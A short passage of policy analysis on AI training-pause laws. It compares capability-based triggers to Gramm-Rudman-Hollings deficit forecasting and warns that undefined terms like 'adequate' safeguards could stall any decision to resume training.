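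A trigger that depends on a model's capabilities shares a weakness with Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. A developer could avoid setting it off by using an optimistic safety test, as Congress avoided cuts by using optimistic deficit forecasts. A fixed date is harder to manipulate, but it may arrive long before or well after the danger.

Even with a fixed date, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for training to resume. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents they must report still had no settled definition. If an AI law ended the pause once safeguards were "adequate", the two blocs could spend just as long arguing over that word.
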